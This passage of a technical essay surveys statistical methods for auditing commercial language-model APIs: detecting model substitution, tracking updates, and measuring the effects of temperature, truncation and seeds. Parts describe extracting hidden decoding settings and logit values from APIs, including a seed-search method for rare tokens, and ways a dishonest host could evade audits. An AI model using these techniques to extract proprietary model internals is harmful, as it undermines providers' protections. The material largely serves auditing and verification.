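where $x$ and $x'$ are completions of the same prompt from the trusted copy, $y$ and $y'$ are completions from the API, and $k$ counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. If the two sources differ, completions resemble each other more within a source than across sources, and the result is above zero. Counting whole completions would be hopeless with so few samples, because a 50-token completion hardly ever repeats.

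With 25 prompts and about ten completions of each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. No audit cost more than a dollar. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

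A customer can run the test without the model's weights if they have another trusted source of its outputs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", which claim to resell access to commercial models, using the official API as the reference. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both failed. The paper warns that a pass doesn't certify a service, because the result covers only the prompts tested.

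Small differences are harder to detect from text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the same test had less than 20% power against quantized versions of smaller models, and usually about 5%, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. Classifiers trained on 10,000 outputs per model version also failed to distinguish quantized models from the originals. Detection is even harder if the host sends only some requests to the cheaper model, because most of the sample is then genuine.

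*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a simple budget for that case. If a fraction ε of requests goes to the substitute, and an answer from the substitute gives it away with probability $q$, then the number of queries needed to see at least one such answer with probability $1-\delta$ is

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

The arithmetic is the same as for a token that never appears. With a 4-bit substitute on 10% of traffic and a prompt that allows many different answers, $q$ was 0.42, so about 72 queries give 95% confidence. With a prompt that allows little variety, $q$ was 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 0.05. The choice of prompt can matter more than the number of draws.

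Substitution is harder to detect because honest hosts may use different temperatures or truncation settings without saying so. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this by measuring how surprising each response is under the claimed model across a range of temperatures. A different model tends to write some responses that are unusual at every temperature in the range. When 10% of responses came from a substitute model, the test detected it with at least 69% power in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests. Its false alarm rate on 26 honest endpoints was at most 6.9%.

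### What one position can reveal

Monitoring is more demanding than a single audit because the customer has to repeat the test all year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap test for APIs that return log-probabilities. The customer sends the prompt "x", requests one token, and reads the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests because servers process requests in varying batches and on different hardware, so the test averages each token's log-probability over ten requests. It then compares the averages from before and after a suspected change.

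To measure their test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. The test distinguished altered models from unaltered ones with an AUC of 91.5%, and it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of 67.0% on the same models. Repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions and comparing accuracy reached 87.8% but cost much more.

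They also followed 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Nobody outside the companies could verify these changes. Of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. For the rest, they look for "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely tokens have almost equal probabilities.

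Suppose two tokens have equal logits and an update moves one of them by 0.01. At temperature 1, the token's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, and seeing that shift at two standard errors takes 160,000 draws. At temperature 0.001, the same shift makes the favoured token about 22,000 times as likely as the other, so an even split turns into the same answer every time. For two tokens, the information that one draw gives about the gap between their logits is

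$$I = \frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

where $p$ is the probability of either token. With an exact tie, $p$ stays at one half and the information grows without limit as T falls. With a clear winner, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially, much faster than $T^2$, and the information vanishes. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for any number of tied tokens.

Exact ties for the most likely token should be very rare, but the limited precision of computer arithmetic creates some, and server noise can then change which token the model returns from one request to the next. To find these ties, the researchers send short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that get more than one answer. They then take 50 reference draws for each chosen prompt. A later check uses five prompts, with three draws for each.

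If two answers to a prompt are perfectly tied, three draws will be identical a quarter of the time, so a unanimous result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. But if all five prompts are still tied, the chance that every one gives a unanimous result is about one in a thousand. With 50 draws in total, five prompts with ten draws each also detected changes better than one prompt with 50.

### The price of hidden scores

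The table compares the tests on slightly altered open models, with costs calculated at GPT-4.1's prices. The border-input figures come from a later experiment with nine models instead of five.

| Test | What the API must return | New queries per test | Published cost per year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | top log-probabilities | 10 | $0.14 | 91.5% |
| Border inputs | text, at temperature 0 | 15 | $2.20 | 90% |
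| Model Equality Testing | text | 250 | $146 | 67.0% |
| Algebra questions | text | 1,000 | $332 | 87.8% |

Judging by the first and third rows of the table, an auditor who loses access to log-probabilities pays a thousand times as much for a worse test. Border inputs remove most of that disadvantage, and the table overstates their relative cost. Their price covers a full test every hour, while the other prices cover one new sample per prompt each hour, so a full test takes ten hours. A full hourly test with log-probabilities would cost about $1.40, not much less than the $2.20 for border inputs. Among the other text-only methods in the later experiment, Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 did best, with an AUC of 88% for $67 a year.

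Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The host's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the host had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model.

The method doesn't work on every endpoint. A search of 131 inexpensive endpoints found border inputs on 73% to 78% of them, depending on the number of prompts and whether the search included reasoning models. Two endpoints could not be tested because they hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. The auditor also needs to control the temperature, but Claude Opus 4.8 does not accept a temperature setting, and the setting has no effect on Gemini 3.6 Flash. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) offers a partial substitute. It identifies models from the distribution of their one-token answers, such as the numbers they return most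 often when asked for a random one. This can distinguish one model from another, but it may miss a small update that leaves the distribution almost unchanged.

A provider can also make audits more expensive without removing any setting. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens per request for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. For a one-letter prompt, that raises the price of a query about twelvefold. OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons for the change, but Cai and colleagues list limited disclosure among the ways a dishonest provider can avoid detection, citing the restrictions that OpenAI and others put on logit bias in response to the 2024 attacks. Those restrictions made it harder to copy parts of a model, but they also removed a cheap way for customers to check which model they were paying for.

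## Changing the temperature, and tokens the sampler never emits

Border inputs work because a temperature near zero magnifies a tiny gap between two logits. A high temperature instead makes rare tokens more common, so a user sees them sooner and can then work out how common they would be at temperature 1.

### Converting the counts back

At temperature T, the log-ratio of two tokens' probabilities is their logit difference divided by T. If the tokens appear $c_i$ and $c_j$ times, then

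$$z_i - z_j \approx T \ln\frac{c_i}{c_j}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx T\sqrt{\frac{1}{c_i} + \frac{1}{c_j}}$$

Multiplying by T restores the original gap, but it also multiplies the error by T. The number of draws needed for an error of $r$ in the gap is

$$N \approx \frac{T^2}{r^2}\left(\frac{1}{q_i} + \frac{1}{q_j}\right)$$

where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the two probabilities at temperature T. For a rare token, doubling the temperature therefore helps only if it makes the token more than four times as likely.

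In the soup model, going from T = 1 to T = 2 raises the probability of "loud" from 0.5% to 4.3%. Estimating its gap from "hot" to within 0.1 then takes about 10,000 draws instead of 21,000. For "hot" and "salty", which are both already common, the same change raises the number of draws from about 530 to 2,000.

The gain depends on how many other rare tokens there are. Suppose one token has probability 0.9 and 100,000 tail tokens have $10^{-6}$ each. At T = 2, every probability becomes proportional to its square root. The top token gets a weight of 0.95 and each tail token only 0.001, but the tail tokens' weights add up to 100. The top token's probability falls to 0.9%, and each tail token's probability rises only to about $10^{-5}$, because all the tail tokens' probabilities rise together. Estimating one tail token's original ratio to the top token within 10% takes about 40 million draws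 at T = 2, compared with 100 million at T = 1.

The table compares this with a distribution in which the rare token has a single rival, which takes all the remaining probability.

| Temperature | Chance of one tail token, 100,000 in the tail | Draws for 10% error | Chance of the rare token, one rival | Draws for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 million |
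| 1.35 | 1 in 126,000 | 23 million | 1 in 27,800 | 5.1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 101,000 | 40 million | 1 in 1,000 | 400,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 270 million | 1 in 17 | 45,000 |

With the long tail, the best temperature is about 1.35, which reduces the number of draws by only a factor of four. No temperature can raise a tail token's probability above 1 in 100,001, so raising the temperature further only adds error. With one rival, raising the temperature keeps reducing the number of draws until T is about 5.8. In general, the best temperature for two tokens is their logit gap divided by 2.4, which makes the rarer one appear about once in 12 draws. The number of draws then grows with the square of the gap, rather than exponentially as it does at T = 1.

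OpenAI allows temperatures only up to 2, which rules out the last row. The older Claude models that still accept a temperature allow at most 1, so changing their temperature doesn't help with rare tokens.

The conversion gives only the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so the user also needs one token's probability at temperature 1. About 1,100 ordinary draws are enough to estimate the top token's probability of 0.9 to within 1%. Multiplying that estimate by the ratio gives the tail token's probability.

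Some uses don't require the conversion. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) asks a model yes-or-no questions and uses a simple statistical model to predict its performance from its probabilities of answering "yes". Where an API withholds these probabilities, the paper suggests replacing each with the share of "yes" answers in a high-temperature sample, and reports that this works about as well. Such a predictor can learn from frequencies at any fixed temperature, since a higher probability still means a higher frequency.

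### Low temperatures and near-ties

Sampling at temperature 0 shows which token has the highest logit but not how far it leads the others. Software that accepts this setting usually handles it as a special case, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes, and may do more than pick the top token. Chauvin and colleagues noticed that many commercial endpoints behaved differently at T = 0 than their behaviour at very low temperatures would suggest, and they suspect hard-coded rules. A user who wants the low-temperature limit may therefore do better with a small positive temperature.

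When two tokens are nearly tied for most likely, sampling at a low temperature measures the gap between their logits precisely. Suppose the logits differ by 0.01. At T = 0.01, the leading token gets 73% of the draws, and 100 draws give the gap to within about 0.002. Matching that precision at T = 1 would take almost 800,000 draws. In practice, server noise limits the precision because it shifts the logits slightly from one request to the next.

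Near-ties are also specific to a model. Chauvin and colleagues found that a border input on one endpoint was more likely to be a border input on another endpoint serving the same model, with an odds ratio of 2.40. Between different models the odds ratio was 1.07, so one model's border inputs barely help predict another's.

A customer can imitate some low temperatures when the provider has removed the setting. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) gives a method for T = 1/n, where n is a whole number, which takes n ordinary draws, keeps the token if they all match, and otherwise starts again. This works because a token with probability $p$ is drawn n times in a row with probability $p^n$, and temperature 1/n makes each token's probability proportional to $p^n$. In the soup model, 56% of pairs match, and 87.9% of the matching pairs are "hot", as in the T = 0.5 column of the first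 table. The method uses only ordinary draws and discards many of them, so it can't reveal anything that counting them all would not. A real temperature setting changes the logits before the draw, so it can reduce the number of draws an estimate needs.

### Recovering someone else's settings

Counting samples gives only the ratio of the conversion formula's two unknowns, the logit gap and the temperature, so knowing either one is enough to calculate the other. In 2023, one group of researchers showed how to recover a service's temperature this way, along with its top-k and top-p settings. Another group worked only on top-k and top-p.

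In *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) imagined a company that builds a writing tool on another company's model and tunes the temperature, top-k and top-p. A competitor wants to copy these settings. Tuning can be expensive because people have to read the results. By the paper's estimate, having 20 people judge 100 paragraphs from each of nine configurations would cost $63,000.

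The competitor needs the underlying model's own probabilities, at least for the top two tokens. GPT-3's API returned these at the time. For a tool that only adds a prompt to a known model, Naseh and colleagues suggest sending it a long text and running the same text through the base model, because the hidden prompt then changes the next-token distribution very little. Writing $p$ for the model's probabilities and $p'$ for the frequencies in the tool's output, the temperature is

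$$T = \frac{\ln(p_i/p_j)}{\ln(p'_i/p'_j)}$$

Top-k and top-p don't affect this estimate as long as both tokens survive. Truncation rescales the probabilities of all surviving tokens by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

Naseh and colleagues used the prompt "Students opened their" on GPT-2 and found that 1,000 draws were too few, while 10,000 gave a good estimate. Across nine combinations of settings, their estimates were between 0.002 and 0.010 too high, with a spread of 0.014 to 0.018. That is about what the statistics predict. The estimate has a standard error of

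$$\frac{T^2}{|z_i - z_j|}\sqrt{\frac{1}{c_i} + \frac{1}{c_j}}$$

which comes to 0.016 for "hot" and "salty" at T = 0.8 after 10,000 draws. The formula also shows that a near-tie, so useful for detecting changes in a model, is useless for measuring temperature. Two equal logits give equal probabilities at every temperature.

Top-k is easier to recover because the user doesn't need to know the model's probabilities. The user sends a few different prompts many times each and counts the distinct next tokens for each prompt. If the count is the same for every prompt, it is probably k.

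The danger is that an allowed token fails to appear. A token with probability $p$ is missing from N draws with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is 0.67% in Naseh and colleagues' example of $p$ = 0.0001 and 50,000 draws. Increasing N costs money, so they recommend increasing $p$ by choosing prompts with a flat next-token distribution. They find these prompts using kurtosis, a statistic that is high for sharply peaked data.

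*Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) builds its method around flat prompts. If all $k$ allowed tokens are equally likely, counting them is the coupon collector's problem, the puzzle of how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of cards. After $2k \ln k$ draws, the probability that a given token is missing is at most $1/k^2$, so the probability that any of the $k$ tokens is missing is at most $1/k$. If the rarest allowed token is $c$ times less likely than it would be under equal probabilities, $2ck \ln(ck)$ draws are still enough.

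The table compares the ideal case with the numbers of draws Naseh and colleagues used on GPT-2, which may be somewhat higher than necessary.

| k | Sufficient if all k tokens are equally likely | Used on GPT-2, T = 1 | Used on GPT-2, T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 204 | 700 | 1,500 |
| 40 | 295 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 60 | 491 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| 80 | 701 | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 921 | 8,000 | 20,000 |

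Real prompts rarely give a flat distribution over the next token. Ippolito and colleagues tried asking for random digits and letters, but the models followed accidental patterns in the examples. If a list of random digits ended in 2, 4, 6, the next digit was usually 8. They settled on lists of random nouns and adverbs, with at most 3,200 draws per prompt. When k was a random number up to 500, their estimate was within five of the true value for 71% to 81% of systems, depending on the model, but exactly right for no more than 44%.

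With top-p, the number of distinct tokens changes with the prompt, since a flatter distribution needs more tokens to reach the threshold. To estimate the threshold, Naseh and colleagues divide a token's original probability by its frequency in the output. After truncation, the sampler divides each surviving probability by the surviving total, so the ratio gives that total. In the soup model with top-p at 0.9, "hot" rises from 70.2% to 73.1%, and the ratio is 0.96. This estimate is too high because "hot" and "salty" together exceed the threshold. The surviving total is never below p, so with enough draws the lowest estimate from several prompts is the best one. On GPT-2, where most tokens have low enough probabilities to keep the excess small, the estimates were within 0.005 of the true values.

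Naseh and colleagues estimated that the worst case, a service that uses both top-k and top-p, takes about 400,000 queries of five tokens each. At the prices of the time, that cost $0.80, $1, $4 and $40 for the four sizes of GPT-3. They attacked only systems they had set up themselves, and identified the right combination of settings in all 100 simulated services. They also tested a defence that replaces one token in ten with a random choice from the likely ones. With this defence, they estimated a true temperature of 0.8 as 0.92. An attacker who knew the replacement rule could probably correct for it, because the distortion is fixed and can be measured by counting.

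Ippolito and colleagues tested a commercial product, ChatGPT, by asking it to name a month, name a date in March, and give the results of rolling a 20-sided and a 100-sided die. Their estimates of top-p ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 and averaged 0.81. Only 14 of the 20 faces ever came up on the 20-sided die.

There is some reason to doubt that estimate, because a face missing from the 115 samples of the 20-sided die may have been rare rather than truncated. A face with a 5% chance would almost certainly have appeared, so the answers did not follow a fair die's distribution. But language models favour some numbers over others, and a face to which the model gave a 1% chance would be missing 31% of the time. A temperature below 1 would also make the rarer faces less likely to appear. The method requires knowing the distribution before truncation, and for ChatGPT the researchers had to use the closest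 match from five versions of GPT-3. Their own tests showed that using another model's distribution is risky. With GPT-2's distributions, they came within 0.05 of the true p for 93% of GPT-2 systems but only 23% of GPT-3 systems.

*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) estimates the temperature from a single text, using the logits that a scoring model assigns at each position. It finds the temperature at which the sum of the chosen tokens' logits equals its expected value under that model. Each position counts as one draw from a different known distribution, so the prompt doesn't have to be repeated. If each position resembled the soup example, a 1,000-token text would determine a temperature of 0.8 to within about 0.035. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detects when a service has departed from an expected temperature and top-p, but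 does not estimate the new values. Its test was more sensitive than two standard alternatives on small Gemma and Llama models.

The original threat has also shrunk, because a business has no temperature or top-p settings to keep secret when it builds on a model whose provider no longer accepts them.

### What truncation removes

Without log-probabilities, estimating a token's probability takes many samples, and truncation can make it impossible. If the sampler sets a token's probability to zero before the draw, the token never appears. Once there are enough draws to establish its absence, more draws at that setting provide no more information about its original probability.

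The user can still learn a limit on the probabilities of tokens the sampler never emits, and that limit depends on the truncation rule. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes two rules besides top-k and top-p: min-p, which compares each token's probability with that of the most likely token, and ε-sampling, which applies a fixed probability cutoff. The limits below assume that the user knows the truncation setting and has taken enough draws to see every surviving token.

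| Rule | What the sampler keeps | What a missing token's absence proves |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | the k most likely tokens | its probability is at most 1/(k + 1) |
| Top-p | the most likely tokens, up to a total of p | all missing tokens together have at most 1 − p |
| Min-p | tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability | its probability is below that fraction of the top token's |
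| ε-sampling | tokens with a probability above ε | its probability is at most ε |

The surviving tokens keep their ratios, so truncation doesn't interfere with estimates of the logit gaps between them. The total variation distance between the original and truncated distributions equals the probability removed, which may be small, but KL(original ‖ truncated) is infinite.

Truncation is common in commercial services. Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) links to the company's technical account of faults that had degraded Claude's answers. An unofficial copy of that account, *a postmortem of three recent issues*, gives Claude's top-p threshold as typically 0.99 or 0.999. At 0.99, the sampler removes at most 1% of the probability, which few users would notice, but that 1% can include nearly the whole vocabulary. In OpenAI's headline test, one runner-up token had a probability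 of about one in nine million, so a sampler with a threshold of 0.99 would almost certainly never return it.

Providers have a reason to truncate other than secrecy. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) argues that a model's tail probabilities are partly errors. The internal vector is too short for the last layer to represent every distribution exactly, so some tokens that should have zero probability get a small positive one. A high enough threshold removes all of these tokens, along with some rare but acceptable ones. This matters little to someone who only wants sensible text, but it removes the evidence someone would need to study the last layer, since the errors come from that layer's structure.

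A user who controls the temperature can sometimes raise it to bring back a token that top-p has removed. If the service applies the temperature before top-p, as Naseh and colleagues assume, the flatter distribution needs more tokens to reach the threshold. In the soup model with top-p at 0.9, "cold" never appears at T = 1. At T = 2, "hot" and "salty" together reach only 84%, so the sampler also keeps "cold", and the user can estimate its logit gap from the counts. This doesn't work against top-k, because changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens.

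If the user can also set k, combining it with temperature can further reduce the number of draws needed. In the long-tail example, setting k to 2 leaves only the top token and whichever tail token the sampler ranks second. The other 99,999 tail tokens no longer take any of the probability, so estimating the gap between the remaining two at T = 2 takes about 380,000 draws instead of 40 million. This helps less for lower-ranked tokens, since sampling the 50,000th token requires including the 49,999 above it.

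*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) raised this possibility in a remark about future work. Its attacks, which led OpenAI and Google to restrict their APIs, all required a logit bias. The paper warned that if providers removed logit bias, "unconstrained temperature and top-k parameters could also leak logit values" over a series of queries. Nobody appears to have published a demonstration since. The most recent work in this line, *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026), still depends on token biases.

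## What a fixed seed reveals

Temperature and truncation change the distribution that the sampler draws from. A seed fixes the random numbers used in sampling without changing that distribution. What a user can learn from a fixed seed depends on what else changes between requests and on whether the user knows which random numbers the seed produces.

### Two ways to turn noise into a token

Sampling software computes each token from the probabilities and some random numbers, called the noise. Given both, only one answer is possible. The method from the soup example, which picks a random point $u$ on a line of probabilities, is inverse-CDF sampling. With $C_t = p_1 + \dots + p_t$ as the running total in vocabulary order, it returns

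$$\text{token} = \min\{t : C_t > u\}$$

The other common method is the Gumbel-max rule. The software draws a separate number $u_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, converts it to $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$, and returns

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right)$$

The conversion gives $g_i$ a Gumbel distribution, so each token's chance of having the highest total is exactly its softmax probability. Suppose the noise for "hot", "salty", "cold" and "loud" is −0.3, 1.2, 0.4 and 1.0. At T = 1 the totals are 4.7, 5.2, 2.4 and 1.0, so the sampler returns "salty". At T = 0.5 the same noise gives totals of 9.7, 9.2, 4.4 and 1.0, so the sampler returns "hot".

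Most modern inference engines use the Gumbel-max rule because it is more efficient on GPUs, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). *Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026) treats a whole answer as a deterministic function of a table of random noise, with one row per position and one column per token in the vocabulary. For a 200-token answer and a vocabulary of 100,000, that table holds 20 million numbers, while inverse-CDF sampling needs 200. With either method, a single seed generates all the random numbers.

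### Repeating a seeded request

If the user doesn't know the noise, a thousand requests with the same prompt and seed give no more information than one draw. They all return "hot" or all return "salty", so counting them gives an estimate of 100% for whichever token came up. Using a new seed for each request makes the draws independent again, but the estimate then needs as many requests as ordinary sampling.

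The mistake is easier to miss when the prompts differ. Someone who draws once from each of many prompts with the same seed may get the same $u$ for the first token of every answer. If $u$ is 0.97, the soup model returns "cold", and the first token for every other prompt is also the one at 0.97 on its line. The provenance test described earlier works with crude estimates because their errors are independent and average out over many prompts. With a shared seed the errors are no longer independent, so adding prompts doesn't average them out.

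### Holding the seed while the prompt changes

Shared noise helps an auditor measure the effect of changing a prompt. Suppose a model recommends approving a loan 60% of the time, and 62% of the time when the applicant has a different name. With independent draws, the two answers differ in about 48% of pairs, nearly always by chance. With the same Gumbel noise, they differ in 2% of pairs, always in the same direction. Estimating the gap with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 19,000 pairs of independent draws, but only about 780 pairs with shared noise. The auditor doesn't need to know the noise, only that it is the same for both prompts. Shared noise doesn't reduce the number of draws needed to estimate the 60% itself.

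Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, work out how often two distributions give the same token under shared noise. If their total variation distance is $D$, then

$$\frac{1-D}{1+D} \le P(\text{same token}) \le 1-D$$

No method of pairing the draws can exceed the upper limit. Gumbel noise reaches the limit in the loan example, and Daliri and colleagues found that it often comes close to the limit on real next-token distributions.

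The change can also be to the model. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, gave several open models the same noise and compared their scores on standard tests. If $R$ and $R'$ are the two models' scores on a question, then

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{independent}}(R-R') = \operatorname{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R-R') + 2\operatorname{Cov}(R,R')$$

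where the covariance is the one under shared noise. Sharing therefore helps if the models tend to succeed on the same questions with the same noise. Between Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, it cut the number of samples needed by 40% on computer science questions. For closely related models the saving reached 75%, and for very different ones it was essentially zero.

Shared noise doesn't suit every comparison, however. Suppose one model gives the better of two answers 50% of the time and another does so 40% of the time. With independent draws, the stronger model wins 30% of comparisons and loses 20%. With shared noise, it wins 10% and loses none. The margin is 10 points either way, but the win rates differ. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that this difference can reorder a ranking of three or more models. In their experiment, Llama 8B tied for first with its 8-bit version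 under independent draws and ranked first alone under shared noise.

With a fixed seed, a user can also get an exact measurement by varying the temperature. In the soup example, the noise favours "salty" by 1.5 and the logits favour "hot" by 1, so the answer switches at T = 1/1.5, or about 0.67. A user who doesn't know the noise can find that temperature by halving the range with each request. If another prompt with the same two leading tokens and the same seed switches at 0.80, its logit gap is 1.2 times as large, because the unknown noise cancels in the ratio. A dozen requests per prompt would locate each switch to within about 0.1%. The method requires an API that samples with the Gumbel-max rule and accepts both a seed and a temperature.

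### When the user knows the noise

When the random number $u$ behind each draw is known, each draw puts a definite bound on the probabilities. Suppose the model uses inverse-CDF sampling, and the token whose segment starts at 0 has probability $p$ = 0.3. If $u$ = 0.28 returns that token, then $p$ is above 0.28. If $u$ = 0.31 returns a different token, then $p$ is at most 0.31. After N draws, the nearest values of $u$ on either side of $p$ are each about 1/N away, so they confine $p$ to an interval about 2/N wide.

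| Draws | Standard error from counting | Width of the bracket when $u$ is known |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.0046 | 0.0002 |

Taking ten times as many draws makes the bracket ten times narrower but reduces the error from counting by a factor of only 3.2. With 100 draws, the midpoint of the bracket has a standard error of about 0.007, less than a sixth of the error from counting.

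A user who can choose the seeds can narrow the bracket far faster by computing $u$ for many seeds on their own computer and sending only the one whose $u$ falls in the middle of the current bracket. Each request then halves the bracket, so 20 requests reduce it to about a millionth of its original width.

In principle, this also works for rare tokens. A token with a probability of one in a million occupies a tiny interval on the line. Finding both ends to the required precision takes fewer than 50 requests, while counting would take 100 million draws. Server noise would probably ruin the measurement in practice, because if the probability of one common token changes by 0.001, every boundary after it can move by 1,000 times the width of the rare token's interval.

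The Gumbel-max rule is sturdier because it compares tokens directly. If token $i$ wins, then for every other token $j$

$$z_i - z_j \ge T\,(g_j - g_i)$$

In the example above, the win for "salty" at T = 1 proves that the logit of "hot" is at most 1.5 higher. A draw in which "hot" wins sets a lower limit. The draws that tighten the bracket are those in which the two tokens nearly tie for first place, and at T = 1 its width after N draws is roughly

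$$\frac{2}{N\,p_i\,p_j}$$

For "hot" and "salty", a thousand draws give a bracket about 0.011 wide, while counting leaves a standard error of 0.07. For "hot" and "loud", the bracket is 0.6 wide, only a modest improvement on counting's standard error of 0.45, because "loud" rarely comes close to being drawn.

Choosing the seeds removes most of the difficulty with rare tokens. Only about one seed in a million produces noise that causes a one-in-a-million token to be sampled, but a user could search tens of millions of seeds offline and send only the one or two dozen most informative to the API. Rarer tokens still require longer searches, but the provider no longer charges for them. Logit biases give similar inequalities without requiring the user to know the noise.

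### How tightly a known seed constrains the output

Karvonen and colleagues use the same inequalities to check whether a host runs the model it advertises. Their verifier has the model's weights and the seed, so it knows both the logits and the noise. It feeds the host's answer through the model and computes, at each position, how far the host's token $t$ falls short of the token $\hat t$ that should have won:

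$$\delta = (z_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (z_t + T g_t)$$

The score is zero when the tokens match. In tests at temperature 1 with top-k and top-p, an honest host and the verifier agreed on nearly every token, even when their hardware differed.

| Model | Tokens that match with the same seed | Tokens that match with a different seed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 79% |
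| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95% to 100% | 85% |

The last column is high because a language model gives one token nearly all the probability at most positions, and noise seldom changes which token is chosen there. For Llama, 24% of tokens disagree when the seed is different, and using the right seed removes almost all of that disagreement.

A 4-bit version of a model matched the original on 92% to 93% of tokens, so a single token is weak evidence. Averaged over 300 tokens, the score distinguished the two with an AUC above 0.999. A test that uses the model's probabilities but not the seed needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens to detect some faults, such as quantization. A dishonest host can also defeat that test by lowering the temperature until the 4-bit model's average log-probability matches the expected value, but the seed-based test still detected this.

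Knowing the seed doesn't help detect every fault. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 changed only about 1% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens, and the seed-based test reached an AUC of just 0.77 after 10,000 tokens. The simpler test did better, because a higher temperature shifts the average log-probability directly.

At temperature 0 the noise has no effect, so the verifier doesn't need a seed. Karvonen and colleagues checked five commercial hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way, using 2,000 prompts. Two were close to their advertised configurations and three diverged more. Two of those three used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest host could pass such a check by running the proper model only for requests at temperature 0.

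These experiments tested verification by a verifier that already had the model's weights, not the recovery of unknown logits. They show that the output can vary very little once the seed is known, which recovery would also require.

### What a seed still fixes in 2026

The calculation requires more reproducibility than commercial seed settings guarantee. In its original guide to the setting, OpenAI said answers would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the request parameters and a "system fingerprint" all matched. The fingerprint identifies the server configuration, which OpenAI expected to change a few times a year. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its own cloud, warns that some variation is common even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer answers are less reproducible.

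OpenAI has deprecated both the seed and the fingerprint, although its older chat interface still lists them. The newer Responses interface has no seed, as a developer points out in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*. Without a fingerprint, a user who keeps the seed fixed and edits the prompt can't tell whether a different answer comes from the edit or from a server update, though sending the old prompt again is a partial check.

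Even an unchanged server can give different answers to identical requests. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, measured this with a large open Qwen model at temperature 0. A thousand requests for 1,000 tokens about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

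The cause is rounding combined with changes in server load. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of additions for each request. Traffic from other customers can therefore shift the logits slightly and change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

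Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. But in a separate test on a smaller model, the best version of the new routines took 42 seconds to finish a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software.

This variation has little effect on estimates of first-token probabilities, because a small shift in the logits rarely changes which token is selected. However, the brackets cannot shrink below the size of the shift. The variation affects long answers much more. If each token had an independent 1% chance of coming out differently, a 200-token answer would repeat exactly only about 13% of the time.

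Recovering probabilities with known noise also requires the exact sampling code, because general descriptions of the software can conflict. Karvonen and colleagues give Hugging Face's library as an example of inverse-CDF sampling, while Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe the default sampler in PyTorch, on which that library runs, as Gumbel-max. Anyone can read the code of vLLM, a popular open-source engine that accepts a seed for each request, but most models that customers reach through it are open-weight, so their probabilities aren't secret. A company would be exposed if it fine-tuned an open model, kept the new weights private, and served the model through vLLM with the seed setting switched on.

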